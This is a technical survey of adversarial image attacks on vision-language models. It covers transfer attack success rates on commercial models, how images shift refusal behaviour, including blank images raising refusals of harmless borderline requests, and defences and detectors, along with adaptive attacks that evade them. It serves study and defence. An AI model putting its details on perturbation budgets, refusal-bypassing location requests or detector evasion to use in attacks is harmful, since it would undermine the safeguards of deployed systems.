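Equal shares can also force bad matches. If cluster B were a patch of sky and the target contained nothing like sky, B's mass would still have to go to some part of the target, and the attack would optimize for a resemblance that might exist only in one public encoder. The 2026 extension, IAU-FOA, relaxes this requirement for altered clusters that have no close counterpart in the target.

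### From GPT-4o to the models of August 2026

In 2025, FOA-Attack succeeded on 75.1% of 1,000 image pairs with GPT-4o, 77.3% with GPT-4.1 and 53.4% with Gemini 2.0. It succeeded much less often with Claude 3.5 (11.9%) and Claude 3.7 (15.8%). M-Attack, an earlier attack, succeeded on 60.3% of pairs with GPT-4o, 60.8% with GPT-4.1 and 44.8% with Gemini 2.0.

To decide whether an attack has succeeded, the researchers ask the commercial model to describe both the altered image and the target. A language model, GPT-4o in the extension, then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as success. The judge's instructions reserve scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions with the same subject but missing details or a different perspective. An attack can therefore succeed by getting the subject right and little else. For GPT-4o, Jia and colleagues also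 give the success rate of FOA-Attack at other thresholds:

| Similarity required | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.8% |
| 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 0.7 | 57.9% |
| 0.8 | 37.2% |
| 0.9 | 11.2% |

The attacker can thus control the subject of the description well, but not its details. In the 2026 experiments, the two weakest attacks had average success rates of 0.1% and 0.6% on six commercial models, so the judge rarely gives unrelated descriptions a score of 0.5 or higher.

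In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested the extension on five recent models, with 1,000 image pairs each. All three attacks used the same public encoders and the same perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Attacked model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
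| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

IAU-FOA beat MPCAttack, the strongest earlier method on average, by 21.5 points. Most of the gain came from the three GPT models, where IAU-FOA roughly doubled the success rate. On Claude Opus 5, the gain was only 7.3 points.

These five models are also a cleaner test than the six slightly older commercial models in the same paper, on which IAU-FOA averaged 75.0%, because Jia and colleagues chose the values of the method's main parameters that worked best on those six.

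Newer models are not consistently harder to attack. When Jia and colleagues reran the 2025 method with more public encoders, it succeeded on 29.6% of pairs with GPT-5.4 and 35.0% with GPT-5.5, less than half the rate on GPT-4o. It succeeded on 47.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58.1% with Claude Opus 4.8, several times the rate on Claude 3.5. The additional encoders may explain part of the rise on Claude models, but not the fall on GPT models. Changes to the companies' vision encoders might explain both, but the companies don't publish them.

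Reasoning before answering seems to give little protection. On the same 100 images, FOA-Attack succeeded 81% of the time against both GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that o3 sometimes remarked on odd visual artefacts but still described the target.

Zhao and colleagues also tested their own attack, M-Attack-V2, on even newer models. It succeeded on 60% of pairs with GPT-6 Astra, 61% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because Zhao and colleagues required a similarity of only 0.3, used a different judge and tested 100 pairs per model. The small number of pairs also makes the results unstable. The success rates for GPT-6 Luna were 58%, 72% and 76% in experiments with apparently the same settings.

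That study also measured success more strictly, by counting how many of a few human-chosen keywords for the target appeared in the description. All of the keywords appeared in 20% of cases on GPT-6 Astra and in 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, where the attack almost always succeeded by the looser criterion.

The budget of 16/255, about 6% of the colour range, is 16 times what adversarial illusions needed with full access to the encoder, so attacks without that access need a much larger budget. Zhao and colleagues found that with a budget of 4/255, no attack succeeded on more than 20% of pairs with any GPT-6 model. With 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of pairs.

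The target doesn't have to resemble the source. Toy experiments on superposition suggested that an attacker can reach a similar class more easily than a dissimilar one. In the main comparison of the 2026 extension, successful pairs were more alike than failed ones on all twelve models, but the difference was tiny. For the commercial models, the average CLIP similarity between source and target was 0.475 for successes and 0.466 for failures.

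### How much the patch matching contributes

Jia and colleagues removed one part of IAU-FOA at a time and repeated the attack on the six older commercial models, with 100 pairs each. The full method succeeded on 85.5% of pairs. These 100 pairs seem easier than the full set of 1,000, since MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 also did about ten points better on them. Removing all patch matching lowered success to 69.2%. Removing only the component that varies the image's brightness and colour during the search, which is unrelated to transport, lowered it slightly more, to 67.5%. Patch matching is therefore only part of the reason for the lead over earlier attacks.

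The evidence for relaxing the equal shares is weaker. Going back to ordinary balanced transport lowered the score by 4.3 points. In a separate comparison on three models, relaxing the shares equally for every cluster did no better than balanced transport (82.0% against 82.3%). Only the version that relaxes them more for poorly matched clusters did better, at 86.0%, which is 11 more images out of 300 than balanced transport.

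Patch matching had looked even less important in the 2025 paper, where removing it lowered success on GPT-4o from 81 to 76 images out of 100.

### Filters and compression

Altered images could fail if the service compresses or filters uploads. The table gives the average success rates on the same six models and 100 pairs after six such treatments.

| Treatment of the image | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack |
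|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% | 64.0% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% | 60.5% |
| Smoothing by total variation | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| ComDefend, a compression network | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| Median filter | 60.5% | 38.2% |
| DISCO, a network that restores images | 58.7% | 38.2% |

Across the six treatments, IAU-FOA still averaged 68.8%. JPEG compression, which had stopped nearly all adversarial illusions on ImageBind, lowered its score by only five points. A change that has to work in several encoders probably depends less on the fine detail that compression removes.

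None of the treatments comes close to stopping the attack, even though the attacker did not prepare for them. An attacker who did might do better, as happened with illusions and JPEG. The experiment also does not measure how the stronger filters affect descriptions of ordinary images, which a company would want to know before using one.

### A theorem about one small step

The 2026 extension includes a theorem on why transport should help an attack transfer. The theorem compares transport with uniform matching, which pulls every altered cluster equally towards every target cluster.

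Let gᵢⱼ be the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the similarity between altered cluster i and target cluster j in a public encoder. Let g_v be the gradient of the altered image's similarity to the target in the attacked model. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Each altered cluster has one true counterpart in the target, and every other pairing costs at least Δ more.
- Making a true pair more similar also helps on the attacked model, so that g_v · gᵢⱼ is about A, a positive number. Making a false pair more similar doesn't help, and there the product is about −B, which is zero or negative. Neither value is off by more than ξ.

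Now let q be the share of the mass that a plan puts on false pairs. Leaving the errors aside, a small step that follows the plan improves the result on the attacked model in proportion to

A(1 − q) − Bq = A − (A + B)q

The less mass on false pairs, the better. With K clusters on each side, uniform matching has q = 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two clusters and 0.9 for ten. For balanced transport with an entropy term of weight w, Jia and colleagues prove that q is at most w log K / Δ. Transport therefore wins if

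w log K / Δ + 2ξ / (A + B) < 1 − 1/K

and the step is small enough for the gradients to remain a good guide.

They give an example with two clusters and a single adjustable number s. Raising s by a small amount increases the similarity of each true pair by that amount and reduces the similarity of each false pair by twice as much. In the attacked model, the similarity to the target equals s. Uniform matching weights all four pairs equally, so the average effect of raising s is (1 + 1 − 2 − 2)/4 = −0.5. It therefore lowers s and moves away from the target. Transport puts more than 99.9% of the mass on the true pairs, so it raises s.

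The example shows that the theorem's conditions can hold, but Jia and colleagues didn't measure either assumption on a real model. The theorem also requires a fairly large Δ. In their experiments w log K was about 0.23 and 1 − 1/K was 0.9, so even with no errors, true pairs would need a lead of at least 0.26 in cosine similarity. Transport might still do better with a smaller lead. In the example of the dog and the grass, cluster B is closer to the dog than to its proper counterpart, which violates the first assumption, but transport still pairs it correctly.

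The theorem depends mostly on the second assumption, which requires that progress in a public encoder is also progress on the attacked model. This comes close to assuming that the attack transfers, so the theorem can show which matching rule is better once attacks transfer, but not why they transfer. Testing this assumption would require the attacked model's gradients, which companies don't reveal but anyone can compute for an open model such as Qwen2.5-VL.

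The theorem also covers a simpler attack than IAU-FOA. It assumes balanced transport and one ordinary gradient step, while IAU-FOA uses relaxed transport and takes many steps that keep only the sign of each gradient. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and state what else would have to hold for the theorem to apply to IAU-FOA. Their experiments don't include uniform matching, so the theorem's comparison remains untested.

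### Why these images transfer when others did not

These results seem to conflict with the 2024 study in which images designed to bypass safety training almost never worked on a second model. Both findings could be right if the two kinds of attack depend on different parts of a model, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

A feature-alignment attack changes what the image seems to show. Every useful vision encoder has to separate dogs from buses, so encoders with separate training may come to represent such content in similar ways, and a language model will normally describe whatever its encoder passes on. The target is also a real photograph, and models are more likely to agree about ordinary images than about unusual inputs. An image aimed at safety training has to bring about a certain behaviour instead. Which change to the visual tokens does that may depend on one particular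 language model and its projector. (The rotation theorem doesn't rule this out, because the attacker changes only the pixels.)

According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL has its own vision encoder instead of CLIP. IAU-FOA used CLIP encoders but no models from the Qwen family, and still succeeded on 82.1% of pairs with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, compared with 88.5% for the CLIP-based LLaVA-1.6. Its 91.0% success rate on InternVL3 14B is weaker evidence of transfer, because the public models it used included a smaller InternVL3 model.

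Zhao and colleagues measured more directly how well an attack on one public encoder carries over to the embeddings of another. Scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 between CLIP encoders, from 0.09 to 0.27 from CLIP to DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and from 0.21 to 0.45 from DINOv2 to CLIP. The table includes no scores for unaltered images, so the absolute values are hard to interpret. Even so, the similarity between encoders appears partial and dependent on how they were trained.

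The success of an attack also depends on how the public encoders divide up the image. Zhao and colleagues found that shifting the view slightly relative to an encoder's grid of square patches changed the direction of the gradient almost completely. They attacked Claude 3.7 through four pairs of public encoders. The pair with larger patches than the others succeeded on 70% of images, and the other three succeeded on 5% to 16%. On GPT-4o the ranking was reversed, with 79% for the pair with larger patches and 91% to 96% for the rest. These differences suggest that encoders do not all represent content in the same way.

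The 2024 images also failed to transfer even between models that shared a language model. The behaviour they were meant to produce therefore can't depend on the language model alone, and the interpretation must also include the projector. The feature-alignment attacks match encoder representations and make a new image for each target, whereas the 2024 study optimized images against the outputs of whole models and aimed to find one image that would work for many requests. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

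An experiment could test whether the goal of an attack or its method better explains the conflict. It would use a family of open models whose encoder, projector and language model can be swapped one at a time. Researchers would compute two sets of images by the same method, from the whole model's output and with the same budget. One set would aim at a false description, and the other at a harmless behaviour, such as always answering in French. If the goal is the better explanation, the false-description images should still work after a change of language model but work less well as the encoders become less alike, while the French-answer images should stop working as soon as the projector or the language model changes. If both sets fail equally often, the method is the better explanation.

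## How attaching an image shifts a model's judgement of a request

An image can change whether a model refuses a request, even if nobody has optimised the image to do so. Attaching a blank white picture makes some models give harmful answers more often and makes others refuse harmless questions. The proposed explanation is that an image may move the request's representation in the language model's hidden layers along the refusal direction, which separates requests the model refuses from those it answers.

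### Measuring a shift along the refusal direction

Researchers usually estimate the refusal direction from two sets of text-only requests, one harmful and one harmless. They record the hidden vector at the last token of each request, because the model computes the first word of its reply from that position. If μ_harmful and μ_harmless are the average vectors of the two sets at some layer, the direction is

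r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The position of any hidden vector h along this direction is

p(h) = (h − μ_harmless) · r / ‖r‖²

The average harmless request has position 0 and the average harmful one has position 1. If an image changes the hidden vector by m, the position changes by m · r / ‖r‖². The part of m perpendicular to r does not affect the position.

Suppose μ_harmless is (1, 1) and μ_harmful is (5, 4), so r = (4, 3) and ‖r‖² = 25. A harmful request lies at (5, 4) without an image and at (0, 4) with one, so the image shifts it by m = (−5, 0). Since m · r = −20, the request's position along r falls by 20/25 = 0.8, from 1 to 0.2. A model that refuses everything above 0.5 would refuse the request without the image and answer it with the image.

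The part of m along r is −0.8r = (−3.2, −2.4), and the remainder is (−1.8, 2.4). Subtracting only the part along r from (0, 4) gives (3.2, 6.4), which is back at position 1 but keeps the rest of the change from the image.

### Images compared with their captions

Zou, Kang and colleagues measured such shifts in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (February 2025). They paired harmful and harmless requests with related images, then made a text-only version of each pair by replacing the image with a caption written by a vision-language model. The two versions differ mainly in modality.

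Linear classifiers trained at each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones were about 90% accurate in the middle layers on the captioned versions, but only about 65% accurate on the versions with images. When a classifier trained on the captioned versions was tested on the versions with images, it labelled about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones.

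With images attached, most requests in both groups ended up on the safe side of the boundary. This suggests a shift in one direction, because images that only made requests harder to judge should move the two groups towards the boundary from opposite sides. The images also mixed the two groups, as shown by the 65% accuracy of a classifier trained on the image versions. If every image had moved its request by the same vector, that classifier would have separated the groups as well as before.

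Zou and colleagues then calculated the cosine similarity between the average shift and the direction from harmful to harmless. It was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. They also added a blank image to the text-only harmful requests, and the similarity was again positive. Since the text was unchanged, they concluded that the shift comes from the visual modality rather than what an image shows.

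The cosine gives the direction of a shift but not its length. In the example above, a shift of (−0.5, 0) has the same cosine of 0.8 as (−5, 0) but lowers the position by only 0.08. A positive cosine is also easy to obtain, because both vectors start from the average harmful text request. If the averages for harmful text, harmless text and images formed an equilateral triangle, the cosine would be 0.5, even though the images would be no closer to the harmless average than to the harmful one. The difference between answered and refused requests is better evidence. But a caption may state the harmful content more plainly than the model can detect it in the image, so some of the shift may occur because the model misses that content.

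### Removing the part of the shift related to safety

Zou and colleagues' correction, ShiftDC, works during inference and needs no training. The model first writes a caption for the image. It then computes the hidden vector for the version with the image, h_image, and for the version with the caption, h_text, and removes the part of their difference that lies along r:

h′ = h_image − [ (h_image − h_text) · r / ‖r‖² ] r

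Taking the dot product of both sides with r gives h′ · r = h_text · r, so the corrected vector has the same position along the refusal direction as the captioned version. Visual information in all other directions remains, but the quality of the caption limits the quality of the correction.

The main test used MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests in 13 categories, with the harmful content in a generated picture, an image of text, or both. The table gives attack success rates before and after the correction.

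| Model | Text only | Picture | Written words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 45.4 → 38.0% | 69.3 → 39.7% | 70.5 → 43.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2% | 37.8 → 30.1% | 60.5 → 32.1% | 58.4 → 34.6% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7% | 48.0 → 40.5% | 72.0 → 43.3% | 72.4 → 44.6% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6% | 43.3 → 37.1% | 69.0 → 41.7% | 69.7 → 46.2% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2% | 49.3 → 43.0% | 74.4 → 45.4% | 76.4 → 46.1% |

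The correction lowered every rate below the text-only rate. Without the correction, pictures produced fewer harmful answers than text alone in three of the five models, so attaching an image doesn't always make such answers more likely. The large increases came from images containing words.

The correction's effect also varies by category, which the averages don't show. Zou and colleagues count any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful, and they report eight of the 13 categories separately for LLaVA-1.5-7B. When the images combined pictures and words, the correction cut the average attack success rate in those eight from 53% to 10%. The overall averages imply that the rate stayed at 97% to 98% in the other five, where the model answered about 92% of requests even in text. The correction can restore only refusals that the model would already give to text.

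It had little effect on ordinary visual tasks. On MM-Vet, a test of visual reasoning, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.5 without it and 30.4 with it, and the largest loss in any model was 1.2 points. The share of harmless requests that the models classified as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. By contrast, an existing defence that adds a warning to the prompt moved both harmless and harmful requests towards refusal, which may explain why such warnings cause unnecessary refusals.

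### Reducing the weight of visual tokens

*Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, May 2025) describes a defence that doesn't need the caption. It multiplies each visual token by a weight between 0 and 1. For every request, it searches for weights that move the hidden vector towards refusal without moving it far from where it started. When tested on 100 harmful requests from an attack benchmark and 100 harmless ones, the search moved the hidden vectors of the harmful requests much further, so harmless requests keep most of their visual information.

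Jiang and colleagues also retested ShiftDC. These are attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with GPT-4o judging the replies:

| Images | No defence | ShiftDC | Token weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures and words | 78.2% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| HADES, pictures | 41.7% | 18.1% | 4.7% |
| HADES, pictures with an optimised perturbation | 75.3% | 61.3% | 2.4% |
| JailBreakV-28K, blank images | 47.3% | 29.1% | 7.3% |

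ShiftDC did worst against optimised perturbations. Jiang and colleagues point out that captions can miss a subtle perturbation. Another possibility is that the perturbation misleads the caption too, or acts mainly along directions that ShiftDC leaves alone. (The 47.3% for blank images doesn't show how much the images contributed, because the table has no text-only rate for the same requests.)

Token weighting was also faster than ShiftDC, taking 4.01 seconds for an average harmless request compared with 10.66 for ShiftDC and 3.65 without a defence. However, on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, it lowered the MM-Vet score for mathematics from 29.2 to 23.8, while recognition stayed at 50.3.

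The low success rates may not hold against an attacker who knows about the defence. Jiang and colleagues approximated such an attacker by removing some of the visual tokens, but didn't optimise images against the weighting.

### A blank image can also increase refusals

In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (September 2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues isolated the effect of attaching an image by adding the same blank white canvas to every request and leaving the text unchanged. The "borderline" requests in the table look harmful but are harmless, and all concern deception or harassment. Each figure is a percentage of 100 requests, first without the canvas and then with it. On a broader set of 300 borderline requests, also covering subjects such as privacy and self-harm, refusals by the first three models rose even more.

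| Model | Refusals of borderline requests | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 63% | 18 → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 → 46% | 6 → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 34% | 11 → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 → 13% | 14 → 13% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54 → 82% | 2 → 1% |
| Pixtral 12B | 4 → 2% | 48 → 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 10 → 2% | 37 → 76% |

The result for LLaVA-1.5 supports Zou and colleagues, who studied the same model. Adding the canvas turned 39 acceptable replies into harmful ones, and no harmful replies became acceptable. But in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-VL, the canvas made refusals more common. Whether an image makes requests look safer therefore depends on the model.

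*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) also found that images shifted refusals in opposite directions in two closely related models. In its tests, a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate for harmful text from 90.7% to 76.9%, whereas any image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's from 85.6% to between 88% and 99%. Five of the ten models tested refused more than 90% of harmful text requests with or without an image.

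Irrelevant properties of the image also affected refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 percentage points more borderline requests with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. Qwen3-VL refused 16 points more with a large canvas than with a small one, while GPT-4o mini's refusals hardly changed with such differences. Input length doesn't explain the effect of size. When Zhang and colleagues added filler text with as many tokens as the largest canvas, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate stayed at 54%, but with the canvas it rose to 86%.

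Telling the model to ignore the image reduced the increase for Claude only from 54 points to 42. The canvas hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model refused more often when a system message told it to disregard any attached file, even though none was attached.

Zhang and colleagues measured only replies, so they can't tell whether the requests moved along the refusal direction, but the pattern would fit such a movement. On three of the four commercial models, the canvas changed refusals of neutral instructions by no more than two points. For example, if a model refuses requests that score above 0.5, a shift of 0.2 would move a borderline request from 0.4 to 0.6 and cause a refusal, while a neutral request would move from 0.05 to 0.25 and still get an answer.

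### The requested kind of answer

A request's position also depends on the form of answer it asks for. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026), Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues kept the image and the harmful intention fixed and asked for either an answer in words or a location in the image, given as a point or a box. They used 15,401 such pairs and five models. Producing a location is called visual grounding, and a robot or a computer-use agent might act on that location directly.

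Every model refused less often when asked for a location. The average refusal rate fell from 62.9% to 19.4% for requests involving direct harm, from 75.9% to 16.7% for requests that relied on stereotypes, and from 43.8% to 12.7% for requests that would endanger people, robots or property.

Shayegani and colleagues estimated the refusal direction from text-only requests and measured each request's position on the scale from 0 to 1. Harmful location requests averaged 0.23 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.08 in VisionReasoner-7B, compared with 0.15 and 0.04 for harmless ones. In both models, harmful requests for an answer in words were closer to the harmful end. Each pair used the same image, so the image alone can't account for the difference.

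After further training that included refusals of location requests, the average position of harmful location requests rose to 0.56 in Qwen3-VL and 0.49 in VisionReasoner, while that of harmless ones rose only to 0.25 and 0.11. When the requests involved direct harm, both models went from refusing to give locations less than 10% of the time to refusing more than 96% of the time. The models therefore refused almost every time with average positions near the middle of the scale, so a request doesn't have to reach position 1 to be refused.

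### Does one direction capture refusal?

The difference between two averages is always a single vector, so it can't show whether refusal depends on one direction or many. Shayegani and colleagues base their method on work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who argued that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. ShiftDC gives some causal support for this in vision-language models, because changing one component of the hidden vector restored many refusals. The estimated direction also seems fairly stable, since Jiang and colleagues needed only 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and using other collections changed the attack success rate under their defence by 2 to 6 points.

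But a model can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it, and a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may represent recognition rather than refusal. VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it answers. When asked for locations based on stereotypes, its written reasoning supported refusing in 64.5% of cases, yet it returned a location in more than 99% of cases. After training to refuse harmful requests only in words, Qwen3-VL also refused 3% or less of location requests, although that experiment used just 20 examples of refusals.

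The zero point of the scale may also be wrong for images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that a direction estimated from text could make models refuse unsafe images. But before the researchers centred the hidden vectors, both safe and unsafe images lay on the refusal side. At one layer of Gemma 3, pushing along the direction made the model reject 96.4% of safe requests. As with the modality gap in encoders, a position measured on a text-based scale may partly reflect the presence of an image rather than the model's judgement of the request.

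The relevant geometry may also change with depth. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that pushing activations along a direction in certain early vision layers of Qwen3-VL-4B could increase or reduce refusals, while certain later layers responded more to changes in activation size. The study listed by MCML found that text attacks also depend on shifts perpendicular to the refusal direction. A single direction is a useful measurement and gives partial control over refusal, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as a complete description.

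### How much of the distance an image covers

The experiments show that in some models an image makes harmful answers more common, even without an optimised attack. An image may also make an optimised attack easier, because the attacker would not have to move the request as far, but this is an inference. If a request starts at position 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the attacker has to move it by 0.5. If an unaltered image has already moved it to 0.6, the attacker only has to move it by another 0.1.

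How much an attacker must change the pixels also depends on how strongly the pixels affect the request's position along r. A request close to the threshold could still be hard to move across it if small pixel changes have little effect. In models such as Qwen3-VL 8B, where a blank image increases refusals, the attacker may also have to start further from the threshold.

Jiang and colleagues' results show that optimisation can add a great deal to the effect of an ordinary picture. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, attacks using HADES pictures succeeded 41.7% of the time without a perturbation and 75.3% with one. These rates don't show whether the perturbation would have needed a larger budget if the picture hadn't already shifted the request.

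Researchers could test whether a harmful request's position along r affects the budget an attack needs. They could measure each request's position with an unaltered image, then find the smallest budget at which an attack changes the model's decision. If position matters, requests closer to the threshold should need smaller budgets within the same model. Moving the same requests away from the threshold by a fixed amount along r, with everything else unchanged, should increase the budget they need.

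## Detecting attacked inputs by their geometry, and training encoders to resist

The defences in earlier sections rebuild an image before encoding it, close the modality gap, or correct a shift in the hidden layers. A service could instead reject inputs whose representations look unusual. It could also retrain the vision encoder so that small pixel changes barely affect the representation.

### How unevenly embeddings fill their space

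A set of embeddings is isotropic if it varies equally in all directions, and anisotropic if it varies much more in some directions than in others. Effective rank expresses this as a number of directions. Put the embeddings in the rows of a matrix, compute its singular values and divide each by their sum. This gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. Then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

effective rank = exp(H)

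If four singular values are equal, each has a share of 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. If their shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is 1.18. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases, because it is the number of non-zero singular values.

In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured lower effective ranks in several vision-language models than in ResNet-50, a classifier trained on labelled photographs. They divided each effective rank by log D, where D is the number of coordinates, but this doesn't make embeddings with different D comparable. Perfectly isotropic embeddings would score 82 with 512 coordinates and 269 with 2,048, so part of the difference may come from D. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, had found a slightly narrower cone in a ResNet than in CLIP's image encoder. It is therefore unclear whether vision-language models are more anisotropic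 than classifiers in general, but a detector only needs clean embeddings to vary much less along some directions than others.

Suppose clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 3 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A shift of 0.5 is unremarkable along the first but is five standard deviations along the second. An attacker who only tries to move the embedding as far as possible will probably move it somewhat along directions like the second, where clean embeddings vary little.

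### Do attacks have to leave the clean region?

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues try to prove that attacked embeddings leave the region where clean ones lie. They derive an optimal attacked embedding

z′ = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z

where z is the clean embedding, Σ is the covariance matrix of clean embeddings and λ is a positive number. This multiplies each component of z by λ/(λ + its variance). With λ = 1 and variances of 9 and 0.01, the multipliers are 0.1 and 0.99, so (3, 0.1) becomes (0.3, 0.099). They describe the result as amplifying the components that point away from the clean region, but the formula amplifies nothing. The second component makes up a larger share of the vector only because the first has shrunk. (The drift towards suppressed directions was ambiguous for the same reason.)

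Their main theorem is that attacked embeddings are, on average, further from random clean embeddings than clean ones are. It assumes that attacked embeddings lie more than three times as far from the clean region as any clean embedding does, but this doesn't guarantee the result. Suppose clean embeddings lie within 0.1 of a line and spread along it with a standard deviation of 10. A point beside the middle of the line, at a distance of 1, is ten times as far from the line as a clean embedding can be. Yet its average distance to clean embeddings is about 8, while two random clean embeddings are about 11 apart on average.

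Measurements on one version of CLIP support the idea better than the theorem does. Attacked embeddings had more of their squared length along the directions that clean embeddings use least. The ten main directions of the clean embeddings also reconstructed attacked embeddings less accurately than clean ones.

### Four measures of distance

GeoDetect compares an input's embedding with those of clean images. It can use any of four scores:

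- The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the ten closest embeddings in a random batch of clean ones.
- The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from the clean mean, in standard deviations along each direction. In the example above, the shift of 0.5 counts as 0.17 along the wide direction and 5 along the narrow one.
- The density score estimates how crowded the clean embeddings are at that point.
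- Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how evenly far away the neighbours are. If r₁, …, r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours and r_max is the largest of them, it equals −1 divided by the average of log(rⱼ/r_max). Distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 give 1.4, and distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 9.1. A point outside a cluster tends to have neighbours at similar distances, and so a high score.

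The first three scores use the image encoder's output and need only a threshold. The fourth combines several layers through a small classifier, which Hasanebrahimi and colleagues trained on clean and attacked examples.

They tested CLIP and two models, ALBEF and TCL, that use a third network to merge the outputs of their image and text encoders. None of these is a multimodal LLM. The attacks were untargeted and changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table gives the AUC for ImageNet photographs. AUC is the percentage of cases in which a random attacked input looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50.

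| Model and what the attack aims at | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50), image embedding | 99.7 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50), image and text together | 99.7 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 98.6 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 91.9 |
| ALBEF, image and text together | 98.6 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| ALBEF, merged embedding | 51.9 | 81.4 | 66.8 | 78.8 |

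Detection is excellent when the attack moves the embedding that the detector examines. An attack on ALBEF's merged embedding can leave the image embedding looking normal, and the nearest-neighbour score then does little better than guessing. On TCL, the same kind of attack gave that score an AUC of only 33.9 for COCO photographs. An AUC below 50 means attacked embeddings tended to be closer to their clean neighbours than clean embeddings were, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

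A detector with a very high AUC can still produce many false alarms. At the threshold that caught 95% of the attacks on CLIP's image embedding, the nearest-neighbour score also flagged 1.6% of clean ImageNet photographs. If one upload in a thousand is an attack, this threshold would give about 17 false alarms for every attack caught.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows how the detector computes its score can try to mislead the model while keeping that score low. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew everything except which clean embeddings the detector would use for comparison. The table gives the detector's AUC against the image-only attack, before and after the attacker adapted to the detector. Flickr30k and COCO are collections of captioned photographs.

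| Model | Nearest neighbours, Flickr30k | Nearest neighbours, COCO | Local dimensionality, Flickr30k | Local dimensionality, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 100.0 → 67.8 | 100.0 → 74.5 | 98.5 → 83.8 | 99.5 → 93.1 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 100.0 → 61.2 | 100.0 → 68.4 | 99.4 → 31.6 | 100.0 → 83.8 |
| ALBEF | 99.8 → 51.4 | 98.5 → 71.5 | 95.0 → 71.8 | 91.8 → 89.9 |
| TCL | 96.1 → 51.3 | 98.0 → 74.2 | 90.9 → 77.2 | 89.3 → 88.7 |

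The conclusion that GeoDetect remains robust is fair for local dimensionality on COCO but wrong for the nearest-neighbour score, which fell to roughly the level of guessing on two models. Local dimensionality is probably harder to evade because the attacker has to make several layers look ordinary at once, but it too fell far below 50 on one CLIP model.

### The shape of a cloud of hidden vectors

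While distances to neighbours describe the surroundings of one embedding, persistent homology describes the shape of a whole set of points. It connects all points closer than some threshold and records what changes as the threshold grows.

Suppose four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Below a threshold of 1, they form four separate components. At 1, the sides of the square connect them into a single component, which is a loop around an empty middle. At about 1.41, the diagonals connect as well. The method fills in the triangle between any three points that are all connected to one another, so the hole is now covered and the loop ends. A barcode records when each component and loop starts and ends. Here it contains three components that end at 1, one that never ends, and a loop that lasts from 1 to 1.41.

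*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to six language models from the Phi-3, Mistral, Mixtral and Llama 3 families, with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each point was the hidden vector at the last token of one input. The attacked inputs contained a retrieved text with hidden instructions that competed with the user's request. Fay and colleagues drew samples of 4,096 inputs, either all clean or all attacked, and summarised each sample's barcode with 41 statistics, such as the number of loops and their average length.

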